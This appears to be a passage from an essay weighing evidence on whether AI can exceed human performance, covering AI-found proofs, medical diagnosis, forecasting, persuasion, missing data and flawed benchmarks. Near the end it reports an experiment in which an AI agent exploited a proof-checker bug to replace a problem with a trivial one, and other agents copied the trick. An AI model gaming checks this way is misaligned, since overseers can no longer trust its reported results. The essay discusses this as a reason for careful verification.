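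The search for elliptic curves of high rank is another case where AI has relied on a human method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Its rank measures how many independent solutions it has among whole numbers and fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This is a good example of machines extending a human idea, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have replaced it.

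It is less clear whether the other proofs contain new concepts. Tao later explained the Jacobian counterexample using a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why three different points can give the same result. But Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step that makes the example work. One number theorist whom Torres cites says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, while others expect its new ideas to be useful elsewhere. People will need to understand the proof better before they can say how new those ideas are.

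The mathematical results therefore don't refute the abstraction barrier, but they show that a machine limited by it could still outperform us. Human concepts allow far more combinations than people have had time to try, so a machine that only combined them could solve problems that no person had managed to solve. A barrier to the kinds of ideas a machine can have is different from the limit claim, which is about how well any mind can do.

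Mathematics also can't test the part of the barrier that concerns the physical world. A physicist who invents a new concept has to find out by experiment whether it fits reality. Genewein and colleagues think machines might advance only as fast as experimental science if they have to do the same. That would slow them but not stop them at the human level.

### Medicine and AI research

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 compared the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, with individual generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent,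 as Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

The system did far better than these physicians, but generalists usually refer such hard cases to specialists, and a team of specialists would probably have done better than 36 per cent. The patients were also simulated, so they couldn't be too frightened to answer or forget to mention a symptom. The study is good evidence that a machine can surpass one type of expert at diagnosis, but it doesn't show how the machine compares with a good hospital.

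Machines still fail at a lot of ordinary expert work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported how well its own AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, did on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models. The company's researchers can presumably do most of this work, so the agents are below expert level on these tasks.

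These failures are a good reason not to call current systems superintelligent. A system that can disprove a famous conjecture but fails at most of the coding tasks in one category does not outperform people at nearly everything. So far, the figures also fit Kelly's prediction that no single machine will be better than us at everything. But they aren't evidence that performance stops at the human level, because the agents haven't reached it. Their success rate doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

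### Are people already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a more specific argument for a human limit. They accept that machines can far outperform people at games like chess, but think few real-world tasks resemble such games. In many other tasks, they say, some error is unavoidable because the world is unpredictable, and people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

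This argument is better than a general appeal to human superiority because it includes a reason for a limit and the results that would count against it. It also rightly compares machines with trained people and teams.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 it reported that the superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), after adjusting for question difficulty. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models had already overtaken the combined forecasts of the general public. If they kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected them to catch up with superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

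These figures supported Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction at the time, but they are over a year old and models have improved much since. The prediction allows a machine to equal trained people, so it would not be refuted if models caught up. If several different models levelled off at about 0.08, that would be good evidence that people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about forecasting if scores kept falling past that level.

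People may not have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters do better than other people, and teams usually do better than individuals, so most forecasters have room to improve. The unavoidable error also depends on what a forecaster knows. The weather a week ahead once seemed largely a matter of chance, but satellites and better computer models have extended useful forecasts by about a day per decade. Elections may be different, because a machine can't measure voters' intentions as directly as a satellite measures clouds.

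The evidence on persuasion already counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. In an experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in an online debate, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can persuade them to act against their interests.

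Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the human persuaders, who were typical people and could earn a bonus for succeeding. It was also better at persuading people to act against their interests by choosing wrong answers, which reduced their earnings.

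However, the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were not professional salespeople or negotiators. People may also have believed the model because they didn't have time to check its claims, and they would probably be more careful if their savings were at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about large sacrifices and trained persuaders. But nobody has shown that trained persuaders are close to the limit of persuasion, and, unlike with forecasts, we have no formula for calculating that limit.

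### Missing data

Sometimes what limits performance is a lack of information, which more data of the same kind doesn't supply. Dominitz and Manski use this problem to question whether current AI is on a path to superintelligence. For example, a US election poll in May 2024 found that 54.4 per cent of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people whom the pollsters approached had answered. If a fraction r of people answer, and a fraction m of those support a candidate, then:

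- support is lowest if nobody else supports the candidate, which gives rm;
- support is highest if everybody else does, which gives rm + (1 − r).

In this poll, the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Contacting ten times as many people would not narrow the range if the same proportion answered. To narrow it, a pollster has to assume something about the people who didn't answer. If their level of support was the same as that of the people who did, the figure would be 54.4 per cent. If the two groups' support differed by at most five percentage points, it would be between 49.5 and 59.3 per cent.

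Medical research has the same problem, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. In Dominitz and Manski's view, intelligence includes the ability to choose assumptions that are believable but still strong enough to be useful. They find that published machine learning methods usually assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones, and they find none that reports a range instead. They therefore see no sign that machines of the current type will be better than humans at choosing assumptions.

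Dominitz and Manski are right that intelligence can't replace missing information, for people or machines. They are less convincing on whether machines will handle this limit worse than experts. They examined the methods that machine learning researchers use to fill gaps in data, but did not test people and a language model on the same problem. A model trained on Manski's work might be able to calculate a range of possible values and justify a sensible assumption. An experiment could compare its assumptions with those of experienced statisticians on surveys where the missing answers later became available. Dominitz and Manski allow that AI may someday find a better approach that people can't currently imagine.

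### Can we trust the test scores?

People who think machines are approaching or passing the human level often cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Landgrebe and Smith, who believe general machine intelligence is impossible, collect evidence that many benchmarks are unreliable. One problem is contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers during training. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could still guess them, which suggests that the models had seen the tests. A review of 55 studies found no method that consistently detects contamination.

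SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software bugs, had faulty questions and questions that models had already seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the test in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including some that rejected working solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a harder version built from private code, while similar models scored more than 70 per cent on the original. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the harder tasks explain part of this difference.

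Faulty marking can make models look worse than they are, whereas contamination makes them look better. Of the test's 500 problems, 82 (59.4 per cent of 138) were flawed. If the marking rejected correct solutions to all 82, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. The best models were scoring close to 80 per cent, so they could have seemed to level off because there were few marks left to gain. Anyone who sees scores flatten near the human level should check for faulty marking first.

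Rankings based on people's preferences have a different problem, selective publication. In Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tested ten equally good versions, and chance typically moved each rating by about 10 points, the highest-rated one would look about 15 points better than it was.

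None of these faults can explain the new mathematical results. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and mathematicians don't accept a proof because it pleases users. But proofs still need careful checking. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick.

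A proof that has passed a computer check is therefore only as good as the check. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed shortly before the Riemann proof appeared:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

The people responsible for Lean and its library ran checks that answer these questions. Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files, looked for hidden assumptions and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker. He found no errors. Ramos and colleagues verified the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, a different system from Lean.

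Correct proofs can still give a misleading impression of how often machines succeed. Daniel Litt observes in Alon and colleagues that AI has produced its best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Companies announce the successes. The proofs show that machines can solve some problems that every human who tried had failed to solve, but no one can tell how often they do so unless companies also publish the failures.
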